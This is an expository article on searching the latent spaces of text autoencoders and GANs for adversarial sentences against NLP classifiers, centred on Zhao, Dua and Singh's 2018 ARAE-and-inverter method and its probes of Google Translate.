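# Adversarial search in the latent space of text autoencoders and generative adversarial networks

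## Adversarial sentences and text models with a continuous latent space

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that is designed to make a model err but still looks valid to a person. Such examples test robustness, because a classifier with high accuracy on ordinary data may fail on slightly different inputs. One way to look for them in text classification is latent search, which turns a whole sentence into a fixed-length vector of real numbers, changes the vector slightly, and turns it back into a sentence. The vector is the sentence's latent code, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. Latent search is appealing because numbers, unlike words, can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Its value depends largely on whether a small change in the numbers makes a small change in meaning.

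In textual entailment, a classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if it may or may not be true. For example, the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" contradicts the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog," on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. This pair is one of the examples on which *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) tests latent search. It comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of about 570,000 labelled pairs of English sentences written by people, which much of the later work also uses. Because SNLI hypotheses are only nine words long on average, they suit a model that has to fit a sentence into one vector, and a single word often decides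 the label.

### Why the image methods do not carry over

The idea of an adversarial example came from work on images, where the search is easy to state. An image is already a list of numbers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ output a chosen wrong label $l$:

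$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Against AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which the eye hardly notices. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then found a shortcut, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the model's training loss $J$ changes with each pixel and shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss:

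$$\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. In their best-known example, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A shift this small is enough because its effects add up across the pixels. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the shift changes the output by $\epsilon m n$, although no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

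These formulas are hard to apply to sentences. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and that one cannot take a gradient with respect to a discrete word. A text model converts each word into a vector, its embedding, and *PerturbScore* (2023) points out that continuous noise can be added only to the embeddings, not to the text itself. But adding a little noise to the embedding of "dog" generally gives a vector that is not the embedding of any word, so no user could type the resulting input. Text also has no equivalent of a change too small to see. Another survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), gives the example of deleting a negation, which changes only a few characters but reverses the sentiment of a sentence.

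### Swapping words and moving codes

Attacks on text models have usually searched over words directly. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that picks a word at random and collects its nearest neighbours in an existing embedding space, adjusted in earlier work so that neighbours tend to be synonyms. The attack discards neighbours to which a language model assigns low probability in that position, then keeps the one that most raises the classifier's probability for the wrong label. A genetic algorithm repeats and recombines such edits. For the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line", replacing "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line" changed a classifier's prediction from entailment to contradiction. The attack succeeded on 70% of the SNLI pairs when allowed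 to change at most a quarter of the words, or two words in a nine-word sentence.

Replacing "runner" with "racer" is about as good as word substitution gets. The same genetic method also produced "a masculine has a device near his mouth", one of the SNLI outputs that *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) reproduces. Later attacks can make the same kind of error. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a comparison attack named BAE turns the headline "Congress Passes Bill Allowing Space Tours" into "Congress senate Bill Allowing Space Tours", which has lost its verb. The attack that the paper proposes changes "Congress" to "Senate" and leaves the grammar intact. Synonym lists don't account for the rest of the sentence, and the filters that people add afterwards catch only some of the errors.

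Latent search leaves the writing to a trained network. An encoder turns the sentence $x$ into a code $z=\mathrm{enc}(x)$, and a decoder turns codes into sentences. The search then tries codes $\tilde z$ near $z$, decodes each one, and looks for the nearest whose sentence receives a different label:

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z - z\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathrm{dec}(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

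The problem is the same as for images, except that the search changes the code instead of the pixels. The latent distance, $\Delta z = \|z^{*}-z\|$, is how far the code moves. The search uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients, so it also works on a classifier whose internals are hidden (a "black-box" attack).

For the sentence about a man walking his dog, Zhao, Dua and Singh obtained a different adversarial sentence for each of three classifiers. For a simple classifier that averages word embeddings, the search returned "The man is walking by the dog". For one built on an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order, it returned "The person is walking a dog". Both sentences changed the label to entailment. For the most accurate classifier, a network that also uses the sentence's grammatical structure, the search returned "A man is winning a race", which changed the label to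 neutral. All three sentences read naturally, and replacing words with synonyms could not have produced any of them. However, the last sentence no longer mentions the dog or the walk.

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) still uses this approach, but attacks a system that outlines the part of an image a query refers to, rather than a classifier. It encodes the query with SONAR, a multilingual text autoencoder with a billion parameters, samples codes from a Gaussian centred on the original code, and decodes them into sentences. It uses reinforcement learning to shift the Gaussian towards sentences that most harm the system's performance.

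### Autoencoders and greedy decoding

Everything now hangs on the network that supplies the codes. The plainest kind is the autoencoder, an encoder and a decoder that engineers train together to reproduce the input. The decoder is nearly always autoregressive: it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the code and on the tokens already written. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

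$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} = -\log p(x\mid z) = -\sum_{t}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},z), \qquad z=\mathrm{enc}(x)$$

which is small when the decoder gives high probability to exactly the words of the original. Training never brings it to zero on all sentences, so the reconstruction, the sentence decoded from an unmoved code, may already differ from the input.

Greedy decoding is one way to turn the decoder's output probabilities into a sentence. It picks the most probable first token, feeds it back into the decoder, picks the most probable second token given the first, and continues until the decoder produces an end marker. The method is fast and always gives the same sentence for the same latent code, but that sentence may not be the most probable overall, since a slightly less likely first word might have led to a much likelier continuation. In latent search, a small move of the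 code changes no words over much of the space, but it can change several words where two tokens are almost equally probable. For example, if the decoder gives "walking" a probability of 0.40 and "winning" 0.38 after "The man is", a slight move may reverse their order. Because later words depend on the verb, "The man is walking his dog" might then become "The man is winning a race".

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, showed how a plain autoencoder decodes codes that belong to no sentence. They encoded "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal", then greedily decoded points between the two codes. The results included "horses are to buy any groceries" and "horses the favorite any animal". The loss explains this well enough. It is computed only at the codes of training sentences, so it does not constrain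 the decoder's output at the points in between, where a latent search has to go.

### Models that shape the space

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) and Bowman and colleagues adapted to sentences, makes a demand on those points. Its encoder maps a sentence to a probability distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over codes, usually a Gaussian with a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each coordinate. The decoder receives a random draw from that distribution and has to recover the sentence from it. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, so named because it never exceeds the log-probability of the data:

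$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\;\le\;\log p(x)$$

The expectation is the reconstruction term. The other is the KL term, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another; here it compares the sentence's distribution with a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian. For Gaussians it equals $\tfrac12\sum_i(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\log\sigma_i^2)$, which is zero only if every mean is 0 and every deviation 1. Without the KL term the encoder would shrink the deviations to almost nothing and the model would be a plain autoencoder again. With it, each sentence occupies a soft region instead of a point, and the regions crowd together around the origin, so that most codes near the centre ought to decode to something grammatical. (If the KL term wins outright, the decoder ignores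 the code, a failure known as posterior collapse.)

People often describe the resulting space as smooth. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) uses the word to mean that altered codes still decode to well-formed sentences. Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, write that the Gaussian prior gives the space an approximately Euclidean geometry, including in recent VAEs built from large pretrained language models. Even if so, neither term of the bound measures meaning. The KL term pulls every sentence towards the same place, and the reconstruction term rewards the exact words of the input but not a paraphrase. If paraphrases end up with neighbouring codes, that is a by-product of training. SONAR is a partial exception because its developers also trained it to translate, which rewards codes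 that keep what a sentence and its translation have in common.

The generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. A generator $G$ turns random noise $s$ into artificial samples, a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample is real, and the two train against each other:

$$\min_G\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{s}[\log(1-D(G(s)))]$$

This objective is notoriously hard to optimise. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, found a variant, the Wasserstein GAN, more stable. It replaces the discriminator with a critic $f_w$ that gives each sample a score instead of a probability:

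$$\min_G\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[f_w(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{s}[f_w(G(s))]$$

The critic must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that its scores for any two samples may differ by at most the distance between those samples. Under that restriction, the largest possible gap between its average scores on real and generated data equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions. This is the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Implementers enforce the restriction approximately, by clipping the critic's weights to a small range or by penalising large gradients.

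Text causes trouble for both versions. The generator learns from gradients that pass back through its output, but choosing the most probable word is not a differentiable step, since a slight change in the generator's parameters either leaves the word as it was or replaces it. Some researchers estimate the missing gradient by reinforcement learning or replace the choice with a smooth approximation. Bowman and colleagues noted that a decoder remains differentiable throughout if it isn't given its own earlier words. Such a decoder writes much worse, however, and on newspaper text the negative log-probability per sentence rose from 101 to 125. The more common solution is to train an autoencoder to convert sentences into continuous codes and back. The generator then produces codes, and the critic compares them with the codes of real sentences, so gradients can pass back to the generator without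 going through a choice of words.

This division of labour goes back to the adversarial autoencoder, which Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Autoencoders*, developed for images. Each round of training has a reconstruction phase, in which encoder and decoder reduce the reconstruction loss, and a regularisation phase, in which a discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws from a prior and the encoder then adjusts to defeat it. The quantity under pressure is the aggregated posterior, the distribution of codes over the whole dataset,

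$$q(z)=\int q(z\mid x)\,p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)\,dx$$

A VAE applies its penalty to each input separately, whereas the adversarial autoencoder only requires the codes as a group to resemble the prior. On handwritten digits with two-dimensional codes, Makhzani and colleagues found that the adversarial model filled the space evenly, while a VAE left gaps. This result may not carry over to sentences, whose codes have a hundred or more dimensions, and filling the space does not ensure that nearby codes decode to similar sentences. For text, Zhao, Kim and colleagues introduced the adversarially regularized autoencoder (ARAE), which also learns the prior. Zhao, Dua and Singh added an inverter to the ARAE that maps codes back to the generator's noise.

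### Four properties of an adversarial sentence

Researchers who use latent search hope that a sentence whose code lies close to the original's will also read well, mean the same and keep the same correct label. These are separate properties, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from measuring one and reporting it as another.

Fluency is how grammatical and natural a sentence reads, whatever it means. The standard automatic measure is perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability it gives each of the $N$ tokens:

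$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Bowman and colleagues report a perplexity of 380 for the decoder that does not receive its earlier words as input, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 380 equally likely words. Low perplexity usually goes with fluent text, but it doesn't measure whether the text still agrees with the original.

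Preserved meaning is harder to measure. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) use Shakespeare to show how it differs from grammaticality. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" is ungrammatical but keeps the meaning, while "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" is grammatical but changes it. BLEU, a machine-translation score that many text-generation papers report, would be of little help here. It takes the share of the new sentence's word sequences, usually of one to four words, that also occur in a reference sentence, averages the shares geometrically, and lowers the result if the new sentence is too short. The "winter's day" sentence scores well because it shares seven of its eight words with the original. Sentence encoders, which compare two sentences by the angle between their vectors, agree better with human judgement,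 but someone still has to choose the largest acceptable angle. Morris and colleagues prefer to ask people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agree that a change preserves the meaning. Two leading synonym attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, where 4 means "agree".

Rewording a sentence can change its correct label without changing its meaning. If the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this. A rewording can also change the meaning but keep the label. In the example from SNLI, "A man is winning a race" and "The man is walking his dog" mean different things, but both contradict the premise about grilling. Even a badly written sentence can keep its label. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, volunteers gave the original label to 98.3% of a sample of film reviews altered by the genetic attack, although this attack had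 produced the awkward phrase "a masculine".

Closeness in latent space depends on the encoder. Two sentences may be close together in one model and far apart in another, so a Δz of 0.2 can't be interpreted without knowing how widely the model spreads its codes. When Zhao, Dua and Singh perturbed the code of "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", the decoded sentences included "A man is playing an acoustic guitar" and "A man is playing with an elephant". They acknowledge that their method assumes small steps stay within the same class. Zinkovich and colleagues make a similar assumption when they penalise the squared distance from the original code to preserve meaning, but they then check meaning and grammar separately, which is safer.

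A candidate adversary is a decoded sentence that the classifier labels differently from the original. It is a valid adversary only if a competent reader would judge the new label wrong. Given the premise "The man walks among the large trees", the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods" is neutral. Latent search changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", and the classifier switched to contradiction. Most readers would agree with the classifier, so this candidate is not valid. If the classifier labelled the original correctly, any candidate with the same correct label is valid. A candidate whose correct label has changed can also be valid, because with three labels the classifier may switch to the wrong one.

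Papers most often report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a candidate. Establishing how many of those candidates are valid requires human readers. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) compares people's accuracy on altered texts with their accuracy on the originals, and uses separate questions about whether the texts seem natural. The reported success rate can be far higher than the rate at which an attack finds valid candidates. When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on meaning and grammar in one synonym attack until human judges were more satisfied with its output, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

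Some of the evidence on latent search comes from using it. Researchers have run attack experiments, tried to use the results to rank, train or defend classifiers, and evaluated the decoded sentences with human judges and automatic measures. The rest is about the latent space itself and comes from mathematical arguments, studies of how text autoencoders train, and direct measurements of what lies near a latent code.

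## Searching near a sentence's code: the 2018 autoencoder and inverter system

Zhao, Dua and Singh presented their search method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018, and researchers have compared several later attacks with it. It is now a historical system, far smaller than today's language models, with a single-layer recurrent network as its decoder and training sentences of at most ten words. But it makes every step of a latent search easy to follow, as well as several ways such a search can go wrong. The text part of the code, which they released as *natural adversary* (2018), builds on the ARAE.

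### Training an ARAE

The model that Zhao, Kim and colleagues trained on SNLI sentences has four networks. The encoder is an LSTM that reads the sentence word by word. Its last internal state, 300 numbers scaled so that the vector has length 1, becomes the code $z$. The decoder is another LSTM, which receives the code afresh at every word it writes. The generator $G$ turns 100 random numbers $s$, drawn from a standard Gaussian, into an artificial code of 300 numbers, and the critic $f_w$ gives any code a score. The objective is to minimise

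$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} + \lambda\, W(q, p_G)$$

where $q$ is the aggregated posterior, the distribution of the codes of real sentences, $p_G$ is the distribution of the generator's codes, $W$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts.

Nobody can evaluate $W$ directly for distributions like these, which is why the model needs a critic. Training repeats three updates, each on a batch of $m$ sentences $x_i$ and, where needed, $m$ noise vectors $s_i$:

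1. The encoder and decoder change their parameters to reduce the average reconstruction loss over the batch.
2. The critic changes its parameters to widen the gap between its average scores for real and artificial codes, $\frac1m\sum_i f_w(\mathrm{enc}(x_i)) - \frac1m\sum_i f_w(G(s_i))$. It then clips every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01. The text model runs this update five times in each round, because the gap approximates $W$ only when the critic is close to the best it can be.
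3. The encoder and the generator change their parameters to narrow the same gap.

In an ordinary GAN, the real data are fixed and only the generator's distribution changes. Here the encoder also changes the distribution of real codes. It lowers the critic's scores for real codes while the generator raises the scores for artificial ones, which brings the two distributions closer together. The encoder is therefore trained to reduce two losses. To keep the reconstruction loss low, it must give different sentences codes that the decoder can tell apart. To keep the gap between the distributions small, it must arrange those codes in a shape that a small generator can imitate. Zhao, Kim and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to the codes at the start of training and gradually reduce it to zero, so the decoder must reconstruct sentences from slightly inaccurate codes, at least early in training.

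A simpler design would drop the generator and push the codes towards a fixed Gaussian, as the adversarial autoencoder does. When Zhao, Kim and colleagues tried this on text, the model collapsed into writing the same few samples, although they note that another group succeeded with a spherical prior. They let the generator learn the prior instead, and concede that a learned prior restrains the codes much less than a fixed one. Still, a small generator can't imitate an arbitrary scatter of points, so the encoder has to simplify its codes to match the generator's. In their experiments, the average length and total variance of the two sets of codes did converge during training, but two distributions can agree on both measures and still differ a good deal. They also found the model quite sensitive to its training settings, and they tested it only on short sentences and black-and-white images of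 digits.

### What the bound covers

Zhao, Kim and colleagues prove a bound on how far the model's sentences, taken as a population, can stray from real ones. They measure this by the total variation distance,

$$\|P_{\mathrm{model}}-P_{\mathrm{data}}\|_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac12\sum_{x}\big|p_{\mathrm{model}}(x)-p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)\big|$$

which is 0 when the model produces every sentence exactly as often as it occurs in the data, and 1 when the model and the data have no sentence in common.

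The argument is short. Suppose that the codes of real sentences have exactly the same distribution as the generator's codes. Then anyone who encodes real sentences and decodes the results gets sentences with the same distribution as the model's own output. The two populations can differ only as far as this round trip fails to return the sentence it began with. When it fails, the decoder has found some other sentence at least as probable as the original, so the original had a probability of at most one half and a reconstruction loss of at least $\log 2$, about 0.69. The share of failures is then at most the average loss divided by 0.69. The bound in the paper is twice that:

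$$\|P_{\mathrm{model}}-P_{\mathrm{data}}\|_{\mathrm{TV}} \;\le\; \frac{2}{\log 2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x\mid z)\big] \qquad\text{if } q = p_G$$

The factor of 2 is unnecessary under this definition of the distance, so the right-hand side can be halved.

Even when halved, the bound rules nothing out for the model they trained. In one of their experiments, the model's average loss on intact sentences was 2.19, which puts the halved bound at about 3.2 (6.3 in the original form), but a total variation distance never exceeds 1. The loss would have to fall below 0.69 before the halved bound excluded anything. The condition $q=p_G$ also does not hold exactly, because training only penalises the difference, using a critic that estimates it imperfectly. The proof also requires the most probable sentence for each code, whereas greedy decoding may return a different one. Zhao, Kim and colleagues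 acknowledge that there are many such approximations and leave their size to future work.

A loss close to zero would not help a latent search much, because the bound does not depend on which sentences have nearby codes. If we swapped the codes of two equally common sentences, such as "A man is playing a guitar" and "Two dogs are running", and adjusted the decoder to match, the reconstruction loss, the distribution of codes and the bound would not change.

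As in a VAE, any closeness between the codes of similar sentences is a by-product of training. Zhao, Kim and colleagues have some evidence that it occurs. They swapped words in a sentence, encoded the jumbled version, and measured how well the decoder could recover the original from that code. With no swaps, a plain autoencoder did better, with a loss of 1.06 against the ARAE's 2.19. After one swap the ARAE was slightly ahead, 4.07 against 4.51, and after four it was well ahead, 7.47 against 9.97. From "A woman sunglasses wearing", the plain autoencoder produced "A woman sunglasses wearing sunglasses", while the ARAE restored "A woman wearing sunglasses". But from "Pets down the galloping street", the ARAE produced "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine", which reads much better than the input but adds a ravine. The experiment also tests changes to the sentence, whereas a latent search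 changes the code and depends on the decoded sentence keeping its meaning.

### The inverter

The ARAE's generator maps noise to codes, but the ARAE has no component that maps codes back to noise. Zhao, Dua and Singh wanted one because they preferred to change the noise rather than change the code directly. The codes of real sentences fill only part of a 300-dimensional space, so a random step away from one of them may end where the decoder has had no training. If the search changes the noise, every code that reaches the decoder comes from the generator, which has learned to produce codes that resemble real ones.

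The 2018 paper illustrates the idea with artificial two-dimensional data. The points lie along a curve, and a classifier separates them with a horizontal line. For a point just below the line, the nearest point with the other label is directly above it, off the curve, where no data can occur. A search through the noise moves along the curve and crosses the line further away, at a point that could occur in the data.

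Their inverter $I$ is a feed-forward network that takes a code and estimates the noise vector behind it. They train it after the ARAE, with

$$\min_I\; \mathbb{E}_x\big\|G(I(\mathrm{enc}(x)))-\mathrm{enc}(x)\big\| \;+\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(s,\,I(G(s))\big)\big]$$

The first term is small when the generator turns the inverter's estimate back into the sentence's code. The second keeps the inverter's estimates distributed like the Gaussian noise they are meant to imitate. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that compares each of two distributions with their average. This is a loose check, because the inverter could pass it while assigning each code the noise vector of another, which only the first term discourages. For images, Zhao, Dua and Singh used the Euclidean distance between each noise vector and its own estimate,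 which is stricter.

They also replaced the ARAE's LSTM encoder with a four-layer convolutional network, because it gave more coherent sentences. The whole path from a sentence to a perturbed sentence is then

$$x \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{enc}\ }\; z\in\mathbb{R}^{300} \;\xrightarrow{\ I\ }\; s'\in\mathbb{R}^{100} \;\xrightarrow{\ +\epsilon\ }\; \tilde s \;\xrightarrow{\ G\ }\; \tilde z\in\mathbb{R}^{300} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{dec}\ }\; \tilde x$$

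where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation. The adversary is the decoded sentence that belongs to the nearest noise vector with a different label:

$$x^{*}=\mathrm{dec}(G(s^{*})), \qquad s^{*}=\arg\min_{\tilde s}\|\tilde s-s'\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\mathrm{dec}(G(\tilde s)))\neq f(x)$$

For textual entailment, $f$ takes a premise and a hypothesis as input, and the search perturbs only the hypothesis. The constraint concerns only the classifier's label, so everything else about the new sentence depends on the space the networks have learned.

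This system represents each sentence with two vectors, a 300-number code and a 100-number noise vector, $z$, and the search moves the noise vector. The Δz that Zhao, Dua and Singh report is therefore a distance between noise vectors. Two independent draws of standard Gaussian noise in 100 dimensions are typically about 14 apart ($\sqrt{200}$), while the average Δz for their three entailment classifiers is between 0.12 and 0.26, less than 2% of that distance. These steps are very small if the inverter's estimates are spread out like real noise. Even so, one sentence about a man walking his dog became "A man is winning a race".

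One possible reason is that the decoder's output changes abruptly. Another is that the sentence had already changed before the search began. Even with $\epsilon=0$, a sentence passes through the encoder, inverter, generator and decoder, each of which can lose information. The constraint compares the new label with $f(x)$, the label of the original sentence, rather than with the label of this reconstruction. Suppose that "The man is walking his dog" comes back as "A man is walking" before any perturbation, and that the classifier labels the shorter sentence neutral. The search will then report an adversary almost at once, at a Δz of 0.01 or less, and the classifier will look extremely fragile even though the perturbation did not cause the change. Comparing with the label of the reconstruction would avoid this, as would excluding every sentence whose reconstruction already changes the label.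 Zhao, Dua and Singh found that adjusting the inverter's estimate for each input, with the other networks fixed, improved the adversaries, so the inverter's errors were evidently large enough to affect the results.

### The two searches

There is no formula for $s^{*}$, so Zhao, Dua and Singh look for it by trial and error. Their basic method, iterative stochastic search, works outward from $s'$ in thin shells, starting at $r=0$. For each shell, it draws $N$ random vectors with lengths between $r$ and $r+\Delta r$, adds each to $s'$, decodes the results and runs the classifier on them. If no label changes, the search moves to the next shell. Otherwise it stops and, among the sentences that changed the label, returns the one whose vector is closest to $s'$.

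For text, they used shells 0.01 wide and 100 samples in each. An adversary at Δz = 0.12 is in the twelfth shell, so finding it takes about 12 × 100 = 1,200 queries to the classifier, and finding one at 0.26 takes about 2,600. The number of queries grows in proportion to the distance, so it is highest for the classifiers that are hardest to fool. For images, with 5,000 samples in each shell, finding an adversarial digit at a distance of 1.24, the average for one of their image classifiers, would take 620,000 queries.

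Many queries on text must be wasted, because neighbouring vectors often decode to the same words. When Zhao, Kim and colleagues moved in equal steps between two random points of their ARAE, the decoder produced "A lady is outside on a racetrack", then "A lot of people is outdoors in an urban setting" three times in a row. A search that kept a record of the sentences it had tested would query the classifier less often, but it would still have to decode every vector.

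Hybrid shrinking search is the faster method. It starts with a wide range and narrows it in two stages. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1 and the nearest label change among the first 100 samples is at 0.40. That becomes the new upper limit, and the search draws another 100 samples between 0 and 0.40. If the nearest change is now at 0.12, the next 100 samples come from between 0 and 0.12. If none of them changes the label, the search raises the lower limit to the midpoint and samples more densely between 0.06 and 0.12, then between 0.09 and 0.12, and so on until the range is less than 0.01 wide. Any label change found along the way resets the lower limit to 0 and the upper limit to the new distance. The final stage works inward from the best distance in shells 0.01 wide and stops after a fixed number of consecutive shells without a label change.

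Zhao, Dua and Singh found this about four times faster than the iterative search, with similar results. The speedup must vary between sentences. In the example, the wide-range stage takes six rounds if it finds no adversary closer than 0.12. Searching three empty shells at the end brings the total to 900 queries, compared with 1,200 for the iterative search. If the second round had found its adversary at 0.26 and later rounds had found nothing closer, the totals would be 1,000 and 2,600. Most of the gain comes from sentences whose adversaries are far away, because the number of shells grows with the distance while the number of halvings grows only with its logarithm.

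Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, still call the search exhaustive and computationally demanding. They replace it with networks trained by gradient descent to perturb a code. This avoids the thousands of trials but requires the classifier's weights, which a black-box attacker does not have. They also object that the 2018 method restricts the vectors from which it generates adversarial examples to a Gaussian, which they think represents the meaning of the inputs poorly.

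### What the search guarantees

Zhao, Dua and Singh write that both algorithms are "guaranteed to find an adversary, i.e. one that upper bounds the optimal adversary". This assumes that an adversary exists. A classifier that gives every hypothesis the same label has none, so the iterative search would widen its radius forever. The hybrid search would stop, because it starts from a fixed upper limit and allows only a set number of empty shells, but it would return nothing. It would also return nothing if the nearest adversary lay beyond the upper limit.

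Random sampling can miss adversaries that exist, because 100 vectors cover very little of a 100-dimensional space. If 1% of the vectors in a shell change the label, all 100 samples will miss them 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$), and if 0.1% do, the samples will miss them 90% of the time. The iterative search then moves outward and never returns to that shell. Far enough from $s'$, it will very probably find a sentence that changes the label, but the decoder's output there has no particular connection with the original sentence.

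The reported Δz is still a valid upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversary, because the search cannot return anything closer than that. If Δz is 0.26, for example, the nearest adversary could be at 0.05. A small Δz shows that the label can change nearby, but a large one may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the search missed closer adversaries by chance. Drawing more samples in each shell would tend to make the same classifier look less robust. Showing that a classifier is safe within some distance would require a lower bound, which sampling cannot provide. The search is also limited to sentences that this particular generator and decoder can produce, so it misses any other adversarial sentence, however close in meaning.

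### What the decoder wrote

Zhao, Dua and Singh also give examples of sentences found near an original sentence when no classifier is involved. They list five for the sentence about a man playing an electric guitar on stage. Besides the ones with the acoustic guitar and the elephant, the man plays "an electric guitar", "an accordion" and "with an electronic device". Zhao, Dua and Singh describe the examples as grammatical and semantically close to the original. All five are grammatical, but none mentions the stage, and "A man is playing with an elephant" doesn't mention music either.

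The word "an" helps explain the elephant. It appears in all five sentences, and once an autoregressive decoder has written it, the next word has to begin with a vowel sound. "Acoustic", "accordion" and "elephant" fit the grammar equally well. The code is supposed to make the decoder choose between them by meaning, but after a small move it evidently did not always do so.

The other example starts from "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach". In the five sentences generated from it, the dogs run on a grassy field, walk along a path and run down a hill, and two of the sentences have only one dog running. None mentions a beach. The sentences in both examples best preserve the outline of an animal or person doing something somewhere, but they change details that often decide an entailment label. If the premise says that the dogs are on sand, a hypothesis about a grassy field has a different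 correct label from one about a beach. Results were also mixed in the pilot study, where people judged some of the adversarial sentences and agreed more that the sentences were grammatical than that they were similar to the originals.

All of this concerns sentences of ten words or fewer. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) tried the method as an alternative to their own word-substitution attack. They report that it did not produce meaningful texts of reasonable length, which ruled it out for restaurant reviews, spam and news articles. They give no figures for this and had their own attack to recommend, but the failure is what one would expect of a model that must encode a whole text in 300 numbers. They also object that users cannot tell the generator what should count as similar. Word substitution lets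 users supply a list of synonyms or, for DNA, the exact set of changes that leave a protein as it was, whereas latent search relies on whatever notion of closeness the training produced.

### Probing Google Translate

The same method can test systems that are not classifiers. On 15 October 2017, Zhao, Dua and Singh used it on Google's English-to-German translation service, with the generator and inverter they had trained on SNLI. Because a translation is not a label, they replaced the condition $f(\tilde x)\neq f(x)$ with a probing function, a yes-or-no test on the English sentence and its translation. They then searched for the nearest sentence that passed.

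One probe was a search for a sentence whose German translation contained *stehen* ("to stand"). Starting from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk", the search found "A man and woman stand on the bench", which Google correctly translated with *stehen*. Other searches turned "People sitting on the floor" into "People standing on the field", again with a correct translation. The German verb changed because the English verb did, so these examples show no fault in the translator. Zhao, Dua and Singh suggest only that such pairs might help someone learn a language.

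Another probe was better aimed. It passed only if the English sentence contained two given verbs and the translation had lost one of them. These are some of the results:

| Original sentence | Sentence the search found | What the German translation meant |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people walking down a city street. | A man walking down a street playing. | A man playing along a street. |
| A man looks back while laughing and walking. | A man is laughing walking down the ground. | A man laughs on the floor. |
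| She is cooking food while wearing a dress. | She is cooking dressed for a wedding. | She cooks for a wedding. |

In another example, "People sitting in a living room eating", the translation service joined the verb *essen* to the preceding noun, so the German describes people sitting in a *Wohnzimmeressen*, roughly a "living-room meal". Zhao, Dua and Singh conclude that the service often dropped English words used as gerunds. The examples show that it did so at the time, but "often" is hard to assess without a count of the sentences they tried.

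Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, name the 2018 system among earlier work that did not explicitly evaluate whether a perturbation preserves meaning. They hold that an adversarial input to a translator should keep the meaning of the source while destroying that of the translation. To measure this they take the similarity $s_{\mathrm{src}}$ of the two source sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fraction $d_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ by which the translation's similarity to a correct reference falls. An attack succeeds if

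$$s_{\mathrm{src}} + d_{\mathrm{tgt}} > 1$$

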